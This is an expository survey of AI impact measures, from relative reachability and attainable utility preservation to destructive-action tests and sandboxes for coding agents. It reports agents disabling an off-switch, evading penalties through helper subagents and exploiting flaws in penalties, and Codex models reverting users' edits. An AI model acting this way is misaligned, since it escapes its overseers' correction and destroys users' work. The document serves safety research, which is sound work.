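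The proof doesn't extend to environments with chance events. Suppose a person who enters a room knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent shouldn't interfere in those cases, but it shouldn't break the vase itself in the other 90%. It would have to know whether the person would have knocked over the vase on that occasion. A simulator can replay the same random events, but the paper leaves open how to do this outside a simulator.

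The program samples ten future tasks at a time, and a small neural network can estimate how easily the agent could complete them. Without the network, the method avoided both side effects and interference in four test environments, but it ran out of memory in a fifth, a puzzle with only three boxes and three coins. With the network, the agent could be trained on that puzzle and caused an average of 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without any such reward. In the two-box version, it caused an average of 0.53 with the network and none with the exact method. Sampling and learning thus made the calculation feasible but the safeguard less reliable, and the test environments were still tiny.

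### Whose options count

Because the penalty counts only losses, it doesn't discourage an agent from gaining power. A robot that takes over a factory without damaging anything can still reach every state it could reach before, along with many new ones, so its penalty is zero. The measure also considers only what the agent can bring about. *Low impact agency* calls such measures indexical. If a robot locks everyone else out of a building and keeps the key, it isn't penalized for the options they lose, because it can still get in.

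An agent might try to evade an indexical measure by building a helper whose actions the measure doesn't count. According to *Low impact agency*, this can defeat a penalty for gaining abilities but not one for losing them. Relative reachability is safe from this trick because it ignores gains in power.

Weighting every state equally also ignores what people care about. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna recounts Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. This hardly matters if the water is ordinary, but it might if the water is special. Krakovna agrees that an impact measure probably can't be useful without some information about human preferences. She still sees an advantage in keeping the measure separate from the rest of what a system learns about human values, since people could inspect that part of the reward more easily. This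 is a more modest hope than the original one, which was that designers could define a big impact without first working out what people value.

Lindner and colleagues return to the problem of chaotic environments. Comparing only broad features of the world, as Armstrong and Levinstein suggest, doesn't fully solve it, because chaos can affect those features too. A more capable system may also need a finer description to predict its effects at all.

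### Two lines of descent

Krakovna and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the MIRI agenda for the problem of side effects. They took mainly the problem from *Concrete Problems*, though it had also suggested a passive baseline. They took the inaction baseline from Armstrong and Levinstein's early proposal for limiting impact, and they name the pair when they define it. Krakovna also said on AXRP that the comparison with inaction "was actually first introduced" in Armstrong and Levinstein's paper.

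The other half of the formula comes from research on safe exploration. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge this source too. They treat the work of Moldovan and Abbeel and of Eysenbach and colleagues as a separate tradition, and take from it the idea of scoring a change by how hard it is to reverse. They then consider whether the agent can reach all states, not only the starting state, and replace the strict rule with a penalty that a valuable task can outweigh. Safe exploration is concerned mainly with what happens while a robot is learning, but the side-effects problem remains afterward if the reward still leaves something out.

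Research on limiting optimization had little visible influence on relative reachability. The 2018 paper thanks Jessica Taylor and others for conversations but doesn't specify the topics. The 2020 paper mentions quantilizers only as an alternative that doesn't reliably prevent side effects.

A similar idea appears in robot planning. In *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), a robot that has to clear a block out of the way considers what people may ask it to do next. A short-sighted planner puts the block in a blue area that the next task needs, and then has to move it again. The anticipatory planner puts the block somewhere harmless, though this takes slightly more effort at first. Like the future-tasks method, it treats side effects as important because they affect later work, but that similarity alone doesn't show that one influenced the other. The anticipatory planner also has no inaction baseline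 in this example, and it tries to save the robot's own future effort.

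## Attainable utility preservation: penalizing changes in what an agent could achieve

Relative reachability does not penalize an agent for taking over a factory, because the agent loses no options. Alexander Turner, a graduate student at Oregon State University, proposed a method he called attainable utility preservation (AUP). It penalizes gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue a range of goals other than its own.

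Turner first described attainable utility preservation in a 2018 LessWrong post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*. That version considered every goal a computer program could express, which no real agent could do. A second post, *penalizing impact via attainable utility preservation*, introduced a paper with a simpler formula. That paper became *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), which replaces the infinite set of goals with a short list of auxiliary goals.

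### The penalty and a vase

Suppose an agent in state s is considering an action a. Its designers have given it n auxiliary goals, which it never has to pursue. For each goal i, the agent estimates Qᵢ(s, a), the total reward it could expect if it took action a and from then on pursued goal i as well as possible. It makes the same estimate for doing nothing, written ∅. Its reward for the action is then

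R(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R is the task reward and λ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty is the average absolute change in what the agent could achieve.

In an invented example, a robot has to cross a room with a vase in the middle. Its auxiliary goals are to arrange flowers in the vase, sweep the floor and reach the window. In the table, each plan is a single action and λ is 1.

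| | Do nothing | Walk through the vase | Walk around it | Walk around it and take the master key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable: flowers | 9 | 0 | 8.5 | 10 |
| Attainable: sweeping | 8 | 7 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Attainable: window | 6 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Average change | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2.33 |
| Average loss | 0 | 3.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Task reward | 0 | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Reward minus change | 0 | 6 | 8 | 7.17 |
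| Reward minus loss | 0 | 6.67 | 8.67 | 9.5 |

Without a penalty, the robot walks through the vase, but the AUP penalty makes it walk around. If the penalty counts only decreases in the robot's ability to achieve goals, the robot takes the master key, because having the key makes every goal easier and so incurs no penalty.

The 2019 paper divides the summed change by the total that the agent could achieve after doing nothing, so that λ does not depend on the units of the auxiliary goals. Walking through the vase then has a penalty of 12/23, or 0.52.

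Turner and colleagues justify the penalty by describing how designers work. Designers specify a reward, watch the agent make mistakes, correct the reward and try again. A correction comes too late if the agent has already wrecked the equipment needed to achieve the right goal. Nobody can write down the right goal in advance, but an agent that stays able to pursue many goals will probably stay able to pursue that one too. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as the designers' belief about how wrong the first reward might be. AUP therefore limits impact to guard against a wrong objective, the hazard that usually motivates limiting optimization.

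### Gains, losses and the off-switch

AUP and relative reachability share one general form:

penalty = Σ wᵢ · f(Vᵢ(after the action) − Vᵢ(baseline))

Vᵢ is how well the agent could do at goal i, and wᵢ is that goal's weight. Relative reachability has one goal per state, which is to reach that state, and its f ignores gains. In AUP, the designers choose the goals and f is the absolute value. Turner and colleagues call relative reachability a special case of AUP, which is right about the goals, but to reproduce it in their experiments they also had to change the baseline and ignore gains.

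Their main reason for penalizing gains as well as losses is to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. Suppose an agent predicts that its operators will switch it off if it does nothing. Once off, it can't achieve any of the auxiliary goals, so hiding from the operators increases what it can achieve. A penalty on all changes discourages this, but a penalty only on losses doesn't. The agent also has no reason to switch itself off if its operators would otherwise leave it running.

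One commenter on the 2018 post objected that the same rule also deters useful behaviour. A button that stops the agent might be a supervisor's signal that it should respect, or an obstacle that it should remove. Removing the button increases what the agent can do in either case, and the penalty doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small gridworlds. The agent earned 1 point for completing its task, and a score it never saw deducted 2 points if it caused a particular side effect:

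- Crate: pushing a crate into a corner for good.
- Person: bumping into someone who is pacing back and forth.
- Off-switch: disabling the switch before it ends the episode.
- Vase: rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back.
- Pallet: stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

In the off-switch test, the best outcome is for the agent to leave the switch alone, even though it then never reaches its goal. For each run of AUP, a program generated auxiliary goals, 30 by default, each of which gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. Most of the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of their surroundings.

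| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, counting only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, learning without a model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
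| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Relative reachability failed the vase test here but passed a similar one in 2018, when Krakovna and colleagues did not discount future states. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five tests if it used their baseline and counted gains as well as losses. The table is therefore evidence for those two choices, but little evidence on whether random goals are a better measure of impact than reachable states. Turner and colleagues also devised the off-switch test, to check for the behaviour they had built AUP to prevent.

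The agent without a model failed that test because its penalty for disabling the switch was too small. If staying switched on is the only auxiliary goal, the agent compares disabling the switch now with doing nothing now and disabling it at the next step. By the paper's calculation, this gives a penalty of 1, whereas a comparison with actually being shut down would give 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 used in the tests. The standard AUP agent avoids this error because it simulates several steps of inaction after each option. The agent with the starting-state baseline also plans ahead, but it compares the result with the start, when it could still disable the switch, so it fails for the same reason.

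The most surprising result was that five random auxiliary goals were enough to keep the agent from pushing the crate into the corner in the crate test. If the goals were unrelated, a designer would have to draw an enormous number before one happened to resemble "don't push the crate into the corner". Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the attainable values of different goals are correlated, so an action that lowers one tends to lower many.

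### SafeLife

The gridworlds had dozens of states. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley built SafeLife, a much harder set of environments with billions of states. They wrote in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that AUP would need further research before it could be applied to such large and changing worlds. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli took up that challenge in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020).

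SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. Small disturbances can spread a long way, and the agent can cause one just by walking past a pattern. The agent earns reward by creating grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones. Green cells don't affect its reward, but the side-effect score compares those present at the end of an episode with those that would have been there without the agent.

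The agent had one auxiliary goal, compared with a default of 30 in the gridworlds. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the reward for the auxiliary goal. A second network then trained for a million steps to learn how well the agent could pursue that goal. Finally, the agent trained on its real task with the penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares this agent with one trained by the same algorithm without the penalty.

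| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

A penalty can't raise the reward of an agent that already acts optimally, but these agents were still learning, and Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have guided them. They also tried a simpler penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value. The agent with this penalty caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent when removing red cells and when there were more green cells. Little changed by itself in those tasks, so the penalty was close to the side-effect score itself. But the agent earned less reward, and it usually earned none where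 yellow cells appeared at random.

The abstract describes the auxiliary goal as "randomly generated", which overstates how arbitrary it was, because the network had learned it from images of the environment. A truly random function of the image removed 48% of the side effects in the task with yellow cells but had little effect in the others. So one goal can be enough, but it matters how the designers obtain it. Agents with four or eight goals did worse than agents with one, the opposite of the gridworld result, and the researchers could not explain why.

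The main comparison tested agents in the same environments they had trained in. Separate runs trained agents on more environments, from eight up to a new one for every episode. Side effects tended to increase, but every version of AUP still caused fewer than the agent without a penalty.

### Getting around the penalty

AUP penalizes changes in what the agent itself could achieve, so it may miss the effects of a helper the agent builds. Suppose the robot in the vase example builds a second robot that takes over the building but leaves the first robot's attainable utilities at exactly 9, 8 and 6. The penalty is then zero. One commenter on the 2018 post imagined a subagent that kills everyone and replaces them with robots that behave as people would have. Simulating many steps of inaction lets AUP detect helpers that will later serve the agent, since they change what it can achieve, but not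 a helper built to keep those values constant. AUP's baseline also moves forward at each step, so once the helper exists, its later actions count as part of what would have happened anyway.

In 2021, Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised the related point with Turner that a broken vase is bad because its owner can no longer use it, whatever the robot can or can't do. Turner replied that it is much easier to list what a robot can do, since its designers already know its actions, than to list everything a person could do. If people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing, there is a limit to how much people can lose. This is a reasonable defence for a robot in a factory, but it assumes that people keep the power to correct the robot, which a helper might take from them.

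The method also needs a harmless way of doing nothing. Turner described an agent that moves down a branching tree and closes off some branches with every step, so it has no neutral action for comparison. He expected impact measures to have a lot of trouble when an agent must quickly make an irreversible choice that depends on the true goal. He considered replacing inaction with a policy that keeps as many goals within reach as possible. This would work with the crate, but on a conveyor belt it would stop the sushi from reaching its natural end, and in the real world it would mean gathering resources. He also had no solution to the case of the open door and the wind.

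Setting λ is easier in some environments than in others. In the vase example, the robot stands still if λ is above 9. Between 9 and 0.375 it walks around the vase, between 0.375 and 0.3 it also takes the key, and below 0.3 it breaks the vase. Turner and colleagues recommend starting with a high λ and lowering it gradually, which in this example produces good behaviour long before bad behaviour. In general, the agent prefers a harmful plan to a good one once λ falls below G/I, where G is the harmful plan's extra score and I is its extra impact. If G is large compared with I, there may be no range of λ that produces good behaviour, a danger Armstrong had pointed out for his own penalty. In SafeLife, there was fairly little room to raise λ. The agent became more cautious when λ ended at 0.5, and at higher values it stopped moving entirely.

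The 2018 post proposed measuring impact in units of a standard act, such as making one paperclip, and giving the agent a budget of those units. A commenter doubted that an agent under such a strict limit could do anything useful. Turner later worried more that the limit would be too loose. He told AXRP that even if researchers built a reliable control for impact, competing companies would each be tempted to allow a little more impact.

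A deeper problem is that the agent still maximizes, so it may exploit a mistake in the penalty. The 2018 post opens with a passage requiring that "no clever strategy" exist for evading the measure. The passage comes from a text called "Safe Impact Measure", which is also the name of an entry on Yudkowsky's 2016 list. Turner replied with a theorem that if an action changes how well the agent can pursue its own goal, the action also changes how well the agent could pursue some other goal. One commenter found the proof unclear. Even if the proof is right, the theorem concerns the infinite set of all goals. An agent whose penalty covers only 30 goals, or one, might find a plan that doesn't change how well it could pursue any of them.

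### A quantilizer weighted by impact

The forum user who suggested deriving a quantilizer's base distribution from an impact measure gave AUP as the example, so that actions with a low AUP penalty would become the ordinary ones. Another participant asked what this would offer beyond an agent that subtracts the penalty from its reward. The answer was that the optimization would be mild inside the algorithm as well as in its effects on the world.

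The suggestion did not specify how probability should depend on the penalty. Suppose a plan's probability is proportional to e^(−penalty) and the robot has only the four plans in the table. The base distribution then gives 67% to doing nothing, 25% to walking around the vase, 7% to taking the key and 1% to breaking the vase. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 walks around the vase 61% of the time, takes the key 33% of the time and breaks the vase 6% of the time. An agent that maximized reward minus penalty would always walk around the vase, so if the penalty is accurate, the quantilizer does worse.

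Quantilizing should help when the penalty is wrong. Suppose we add a disastrous plan with a task reward of 12 and a penalty mistakenly set to zero. The maximizer always chooses it. With so few plans, the quantilizer does too, because the disastrous plan makes up 40% of the new base distribution. If there were a thousand harmless plans with no penalty, the disastrous one would have a base probability of at most about 0.1%, and the quantilizer would choose it at most about 0.5% of the time. The combination therefore protects against disastrous plans that escape the penalty only if harmless plans greatly outnumber them, which designers would have trouble checking.

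Neither this suggestion nor Jeremy Gillen's idea of adding Turner's penalty to a quantilizer appears to have led to a published experiment.

### From random goals to power

Turner told AXRP that when he wrote the 2019 paper, he had "no idea" in formal terms why preserving random goals should protect the things people care about. He wrote his next major paper, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, with Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Prasad Tadepalli to find out what about the structure of the world makes this happen. An early version appeared in his series *Reframing Impact*, which lists the post "Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs" under the heading "How agents impact each other" (TurnTrout, 2019).

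In this work, power means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Many goals favour power because it gives an agent more outcomes to choose from. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes gets a random reward from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is the best choice for three-quarters of such goals. If staying on gave the agent 99 outcomes to choose from, the share would be 99%.

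The same structure helps explain why AUP can work with goals that nobody chose carefully. An action that gives the agent more power improves its prospects for most goals, so the change is likely to show up even in a few goals picked at random. An action that destroys options will show up for the same reason. The argument applies to agents that act optimally for goals drawn at random. A trained system may not act optimally or have randomly drawn goals, so the theorems don't give the probability that a particular system will seek power.

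The offshoot changed Turner's view of the original project. He came to think that an agent maximizing almost any objective would cause a catastrophe, and that maximizing an objective was probably the wrong way to describe a safe system. By 2021 he was less hopeful that impact measures could make a very powerful AI safe, though he still saw a practical use for them in robots that might break things. His 2022 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, includes the AUP work.

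### Sources and successors

AUP clearly belongs to the line of impact measures. The 2018 post uses Yudkowsky's example of pink cars. The 2019 paper cites Armstrong and Levinstein, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and research on safe exploration, and it explicitly follows Krakovna and colleagues in dividing an impact measure into a baseline and a deviation measure. The auxiliary goals are Turner's own addition. Neither the 2019 nor the 2020 paper cites work on quantilizers. Turner knew about mild optimization by 2020, when he helped write a definition of it, but the documented links between AUP and quantilizers are later suggestions for combining them.

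Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses AUP as one part of a larger design. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or switch it off. Aran Nayebi's agent has five utilities, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't compensate for a violation higher up the list. The fourth utility is an AUP penalty for an agent that can't observe everything:

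(1/k) · Σ |E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|

Here b is what the agent believes about the world before it acts, b′ is what it believes afterwards, and the uᵢ are k auxiliary utilities. Nayebi credits the method to Turner and colleagues, so this is another stated line of descent. The second utility has the same form, but its only auxiliary utility is whether the off-switch works.

Nayebi's penalty is weaker than Turner's in two respects. Turner's Qᵢ measures what the agent could go on to achieve, while Nayebi's uᵢ describes the state the agent is in, so his penalty detects lost options only if the designers choose auxiliaries that express an ability, as the off-switch one does. It also assumes that the world would stay as it is if the agent did nothing, so it could count changes that would have happened anyway.

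The design answers the subagent objection by requiring every agent the system creates to inherit the same five utilities. Nayebi proves that the probability of a violation stays bounded if the system learns the utilities with small errors. He also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever become unsafe. The paper suggests ways to implement the design in language models, such as measuring AUP distances in a model's internal representations, but nobody has yet shown that such distances track real side effects.

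The most direct recent use is by Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They keep the shape of Turner's penalty but replace the attainable values with scores from a panel of overseers, which can be smaller language models:

Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

Here qᵢ is an overseer's score for an action and a₀ is a cautious default. Using these scores removes the need to learn how well an agent could pursue each auxiliary goal. The formula now measures how differently the overseers judge an action and the default, so it measures impact only if their scores do. It penalizes an action they all consider much better than the default as heavily as one they consider much worse.

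Overman and Bayati also address the choice of λ. After each action, the program observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

λ ← λ + η · (ℓ − α)

The designers choose α, the rate of bad outcomes they will accept, and η, which scales each adjustment to λ. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a full violation raises λ by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01, so nine clean steps cancel one violation. The long-run rate of violations can't exceed α if the default is always safe and the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from the default.

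They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures in which people have labelled the unethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 oversaw it. In one game, the player without a penalty had a violation rate of 21.5% and an average reward of 54.0. With a target violation rate of 15%, the actual rate was 12.7% and the reward was 55.5. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2% and the reward was 39.5, not far above the 35.0 of an agent that always took the safest option. The default action in each situation was the one with the fewest violations, so the experiment supplied the safe choice that designers would normally have to find. In a separate coding test with a deliberately misaligned agent, violation rates also stayed close to their targets, though the agent completed fewer tasks than it did without oversight.

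The guarantee concerns an average, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. An agent that has gone a long time without a violation will also have a low λ when a dangerous opportunity appears. Turner's λ is fixed, so it doesn't fall, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the rate of harm.

*From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026), a research agenda for groups of AI agents, returns to Filan's question about whose options matter. It contrasts AUP, which protects a single agent's future options, with its aim of preserving a supervisor's ability to intervene as agents come to depend on one another. One proposed experiment would compare periodic checks on that ability with fixed restrictions and with explicit handoffs between agents.

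## Rules against destructive actions in current AI agents

Coding agents can cause the kind of accident that researchers designed impact measures to prevent. OpenAI's Codex, for example, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer, so if asked to "clean the folder", it may permanently delete work that isn't saved elsewhere. Developers try to prevent this by training agents to leave users' work alone, giving them written guidance about harm, and limiting what they can do without permission. None of these methods scores impact with a formula, but the developers still had to decide which changes count and what to compare them with.

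### Training Codex to leave a user's edits alone

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests and safeguards, describes training against "data-destructive actions" and a new test for them. OpenAI had noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt such actions when they found edits the user had made during the task. During reinforcement learning, a simulated user therefore made edits that conflicted with the model's work, and the model earned a reward if it did not revert them.

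Only the loss of the user's edits counts as impact here. The designers decided in advance that these edits matter, so nobody has to score the agent's other effects. The baseline is the workspace with everything the user has added so far. If the baseline were the starting state, the user's edits would count as unwanted changes, and the agent would have a reason to revert them, as the gridworld agent had a reason to take the sushi off the conveyor belt. The Codex models' original fault looked much the same, though OpenAI doesn't explain what caused it.

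The table gives the scores in OpenAI's cards from November 2025 to July 2026. Higher scores are better, and a dash means OpenAI's sections on destructive actions report no score. The last two columns come from a harder test of whether an agent can undo its own work.

| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Reverts its own changes perfectly | Preserves the user's work while reverting |
|---|---|---|---|
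| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | – | – |

The largest rise in avoidance of destructive actions, from 0.76 to 0.88, came with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Training may not explain the rise, because OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) had already described the same training with a simulated user. The new safeguard in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) is extra prompting for the agent to clarify conflicting edits with the user before it continues.

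OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) confirms that OpenAI had tested and deployed earlier models with additional cautious instructions, and that it trained the GPT-5.6 models to do without them. Sol, the largest of the three, scored 0.83, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 in the same comparison, slightly below its original 0.90. Some of the earlier progress therefore probably came from the instructions, but the published scores don't show how much. The cards don't give the number of test cases or margins of error for these scores, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

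An agent can avoid destroying anything by doing very little. OpenAI also reports a combined score, which requires the agent to complete a task correctly without overwriting data it should have kept. Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44, Terra 0.37 and Luna 0.32. If the combined score and the score for preserving data are shares of the same runs, Sol failed the task in nearly half of the runs in which it preserved the data. The tasks are hard, so many of those failures may be unrelated to caution. But the combined score would be low for an agent that was safe only because it was inactive, and too heavy an impact penalty tends to produce such agents.

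### Reverting only the agent's own changes

Users sometimes ask an agent to undo its work, which is risky if they or other agents have been editing the same files. Suppose an agent changes three files while the user corrects a line in one of them. Restoring all three files from the original copies would destroy the user's correction. The agent has to remove only its own changes.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes training for this situation. After a long run, the agent had to revert its own changes while protecting a simulated user's work. The ideal result is roughly the workspace that would exist if the agent had done nothing and the user had kept working. This is an inaction baseline, which is much easier to apply to files than to the wider world because software can record who changed each line. Researchers on impact measures worried that agents might undo the useful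 results of a task, but here the user has asked the agent to undo its changes.

GPT-5.3-Codex was better than its predecessor at avoiding destructive actions but worse at reverting its own changes. An agent can learn to leave a user's edits alone without learning to tell them apart from its own. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a large improvement in reversion, but GPT-5.5 still reverted its changes perfectly only about half the time on deliberately challenging cases.

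OpenAI's sections on destructive actions cite no work on impact measures. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had some co-authors who worked at OpenAI in 2016, so influence is possible, but the published evidence shows only that the edit-preserving reward and the reversion training resemble impact measures.

### Reversibility in Claude's constitution

Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. Claude's first priority is not to undermine appropriate human oversight of AI, and its second is to be ethical, which includes avoiding harmful actions. When an action might do harm, Claude should consider how likely, severe and reversible the harm would be and how many people it would affect. Claude should also consider its counterfactual impact. For example, refusing to give a user freely available information would prevent little harm.

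Two of these factors have counterparts in impact measures. Relative reachability also treats irreversible changes as worse, and the purpose of an inaction baseline is to make a counterfactual comparison. But the constitution's factors are about harm, whereas Armstrong hoped to limit large changes without first defining which ones are harmful. The constitution doesn't assign weights to the factors, so Claude has to judge how to balance them in each case.

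This makes the guidance more flexible than a formula. Claude can recognize that deleting a temporary file is harmless and that deleting the only copy of a thesis is not, even if neither file can be recovered. The disadvantage is that Claude judges its own actions. If training has given it a mistaken idea of harm, the same mistake may affect both its choice of action and its assessment of that action. A separate impact penalty could still catch the error if the penalty covered the relevant change.

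Such texts can affect a model through training as well as through the instructions it receives. Anthropic wrote the constitution partly to be "a useful artifact for training". In constitutional AI, a method published in 2022, an AI system gives feedback based on written principles, partly replacing human judgement. Anthropic's previous constitution listed separate principles. The new one explains the reasons behind them, because Anthropic wants Claude to handle situations that no rule anticipated. However, it acknowledges that specific rules can make a model more predictable. OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained Astra on many examples of how its principles apply in realistic situations.

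Chris Olah co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, which includes early research on side effects, and made significant contributions to the constitution. This makes it more plausible that the research influenced the constitution. But the constitution gives no source for its list of factors, and people in many fields weigh the probability, severity and reversibility of harm, so this too is only a resemblance.

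### Limited permissions and confirmation

Limits on an agent's permissions have a much older source. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, which holds that every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. The principle limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks.

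Codex applies this principle by working in a sandbox, an isolated environment. According to OpenAI, the agent by default can edit files only in the current workspace and has no network access. In the cloud, it runs in a container on OpenAI's computers. On a user's own machine, the operating system's security features enforce the limits. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the user can approve running it outside with full access.

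OpenAI originally allowed the cloud version of Codex no network access. Users wanted more flexibility, for instance because an agent may need to install software they forgot to include. They can now choose which sites the agent may visit in each project. The blogger thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, found it odd that OpenAI restricts Codex more than Anthropic restricts its coding agent, Claude Code, but thought the decision wise given the models' different abilities and risks.

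The developer and the user set a sandbox's boundary, and software blocks whatever crosses it, whether the effect would be large or small. A sandbox has no baseline or measure of impact, so inside the boundary it permits both correcting a comma and deleting the whole project. In the disk-space example, it would protect the backups only if they lay outside the agent's workspace. But unlike training, a sandbox doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

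OpenAI's description of the sandbox cites neither Saltzer and Schroeder nor research on impact measures. Progent (2025), a research tool, draws more clearly on computer security. It uses a policy language to grant each of an agent's tool calls the least privilege it needs, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026).

Asking for confirmation is closer to another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, separation of privilege, under which an action needs two keys. For example, the agent proposes a purchase and the user must approve it. Earlier OpenAI models learned a single confirmation policy during training, but OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 Thinking to follow a policy written in its instructions, which the company can update quickly and other developers can adapt to their own products. In tests of seven models from GPT-5.2 Thinking to the GPT-5.6 family, scores were at least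 0.98 for financial transactions and high-stakes messages, and between 0.91 and 0.94 for confirmation in general.

The Astra card compares models with and without this policy in realistic workplace applications, such as email and project management. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and resources that were easy to mix up, but each had a safe solution. The table gives the percentage of misaligned outcomes.

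| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Service disruption | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The policy helped Sol most with transactions, which an agent can usually recognize before it acts. It did not reduce service disruptions, perhaps because an agent doesn't ask about an effect it fails to foresee. The disruption rates are so low that the small increases may be due to chance. The zero rates for destructive actions come from a limited set of tests and don't show that such actions never happen.

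Confirmation also requires the agent to know when to ask and the user to judge the request correctly. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, none of the trained agents learned to ask when it was unclear which contact the user meant. The paper concludes that agents need positive examples of asking, as well as examples of mistakes. Users can also misjudge a request. In the disk-space example, some administrators would presumably approve deleting old backups, since they often do it themselves.

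Undo repairs damage that permissions and confirmation have failed to prevent. An agent can often restore a file, but it can't unsend an email that someone has read, so there is good reason to require confirmation for messages and purchases even if the agent may edit files freely. This approach uses reversibility as a criterion, as Krakovna and colleagues did, but the developer only has to classify actions roughly, not calculate which future states remain reachable.

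### Formal impact measures for language-model agents

Researchers have also begun to apply explicit impact measures to language-model agents. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that existing measures work only in fairly simple environments such as gridworlds. These measures require someone to observe the state of the world, and an advanced agent may operate in places that nobody can observe completely.

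Overman and Bayati's penalty avoids part of this problem because it needs only evaluators' scores for the agent's candidate actions. The designers still have to choose a default action for comparison. Overman and Bayati suggest doing nothing, taking the action with the least known harm, or taking the one on which the evaluators' scores vary least. These choices can differ considerably. If a server is overheating, doing nothing may cause more damage than shutting it down. Evaluators may also agree about an action because they share the same mistake.

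Overman and Bayati base their penalty on attainable utility preservation, and also cite Armstrong and Levinstein's paper and relative reachability. Researchers have therefore explicitly drawn on formal impact measures for language-model agents, though so far only in experiments. OpenAI doesn't mention any such penalty in its sections on destructive actions and confirmation.

Other research addresses reversibility without using a full impact measure. *Small agents should know what their tools do* examines whether an agent understands the effects of its tools, and lists relative reachability among earlier approaches to that subject. It also describes work from 2021 in which a program learned reversibility from the order of events. If whole vases appear before broken ones but never after them, breaking a vase is probably irreversible. A 2026 system called POLAR blocks tool calls whose effects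 are hard to reverse. A strict block of this kind would have the same drawback as the early rules for safe exploration.

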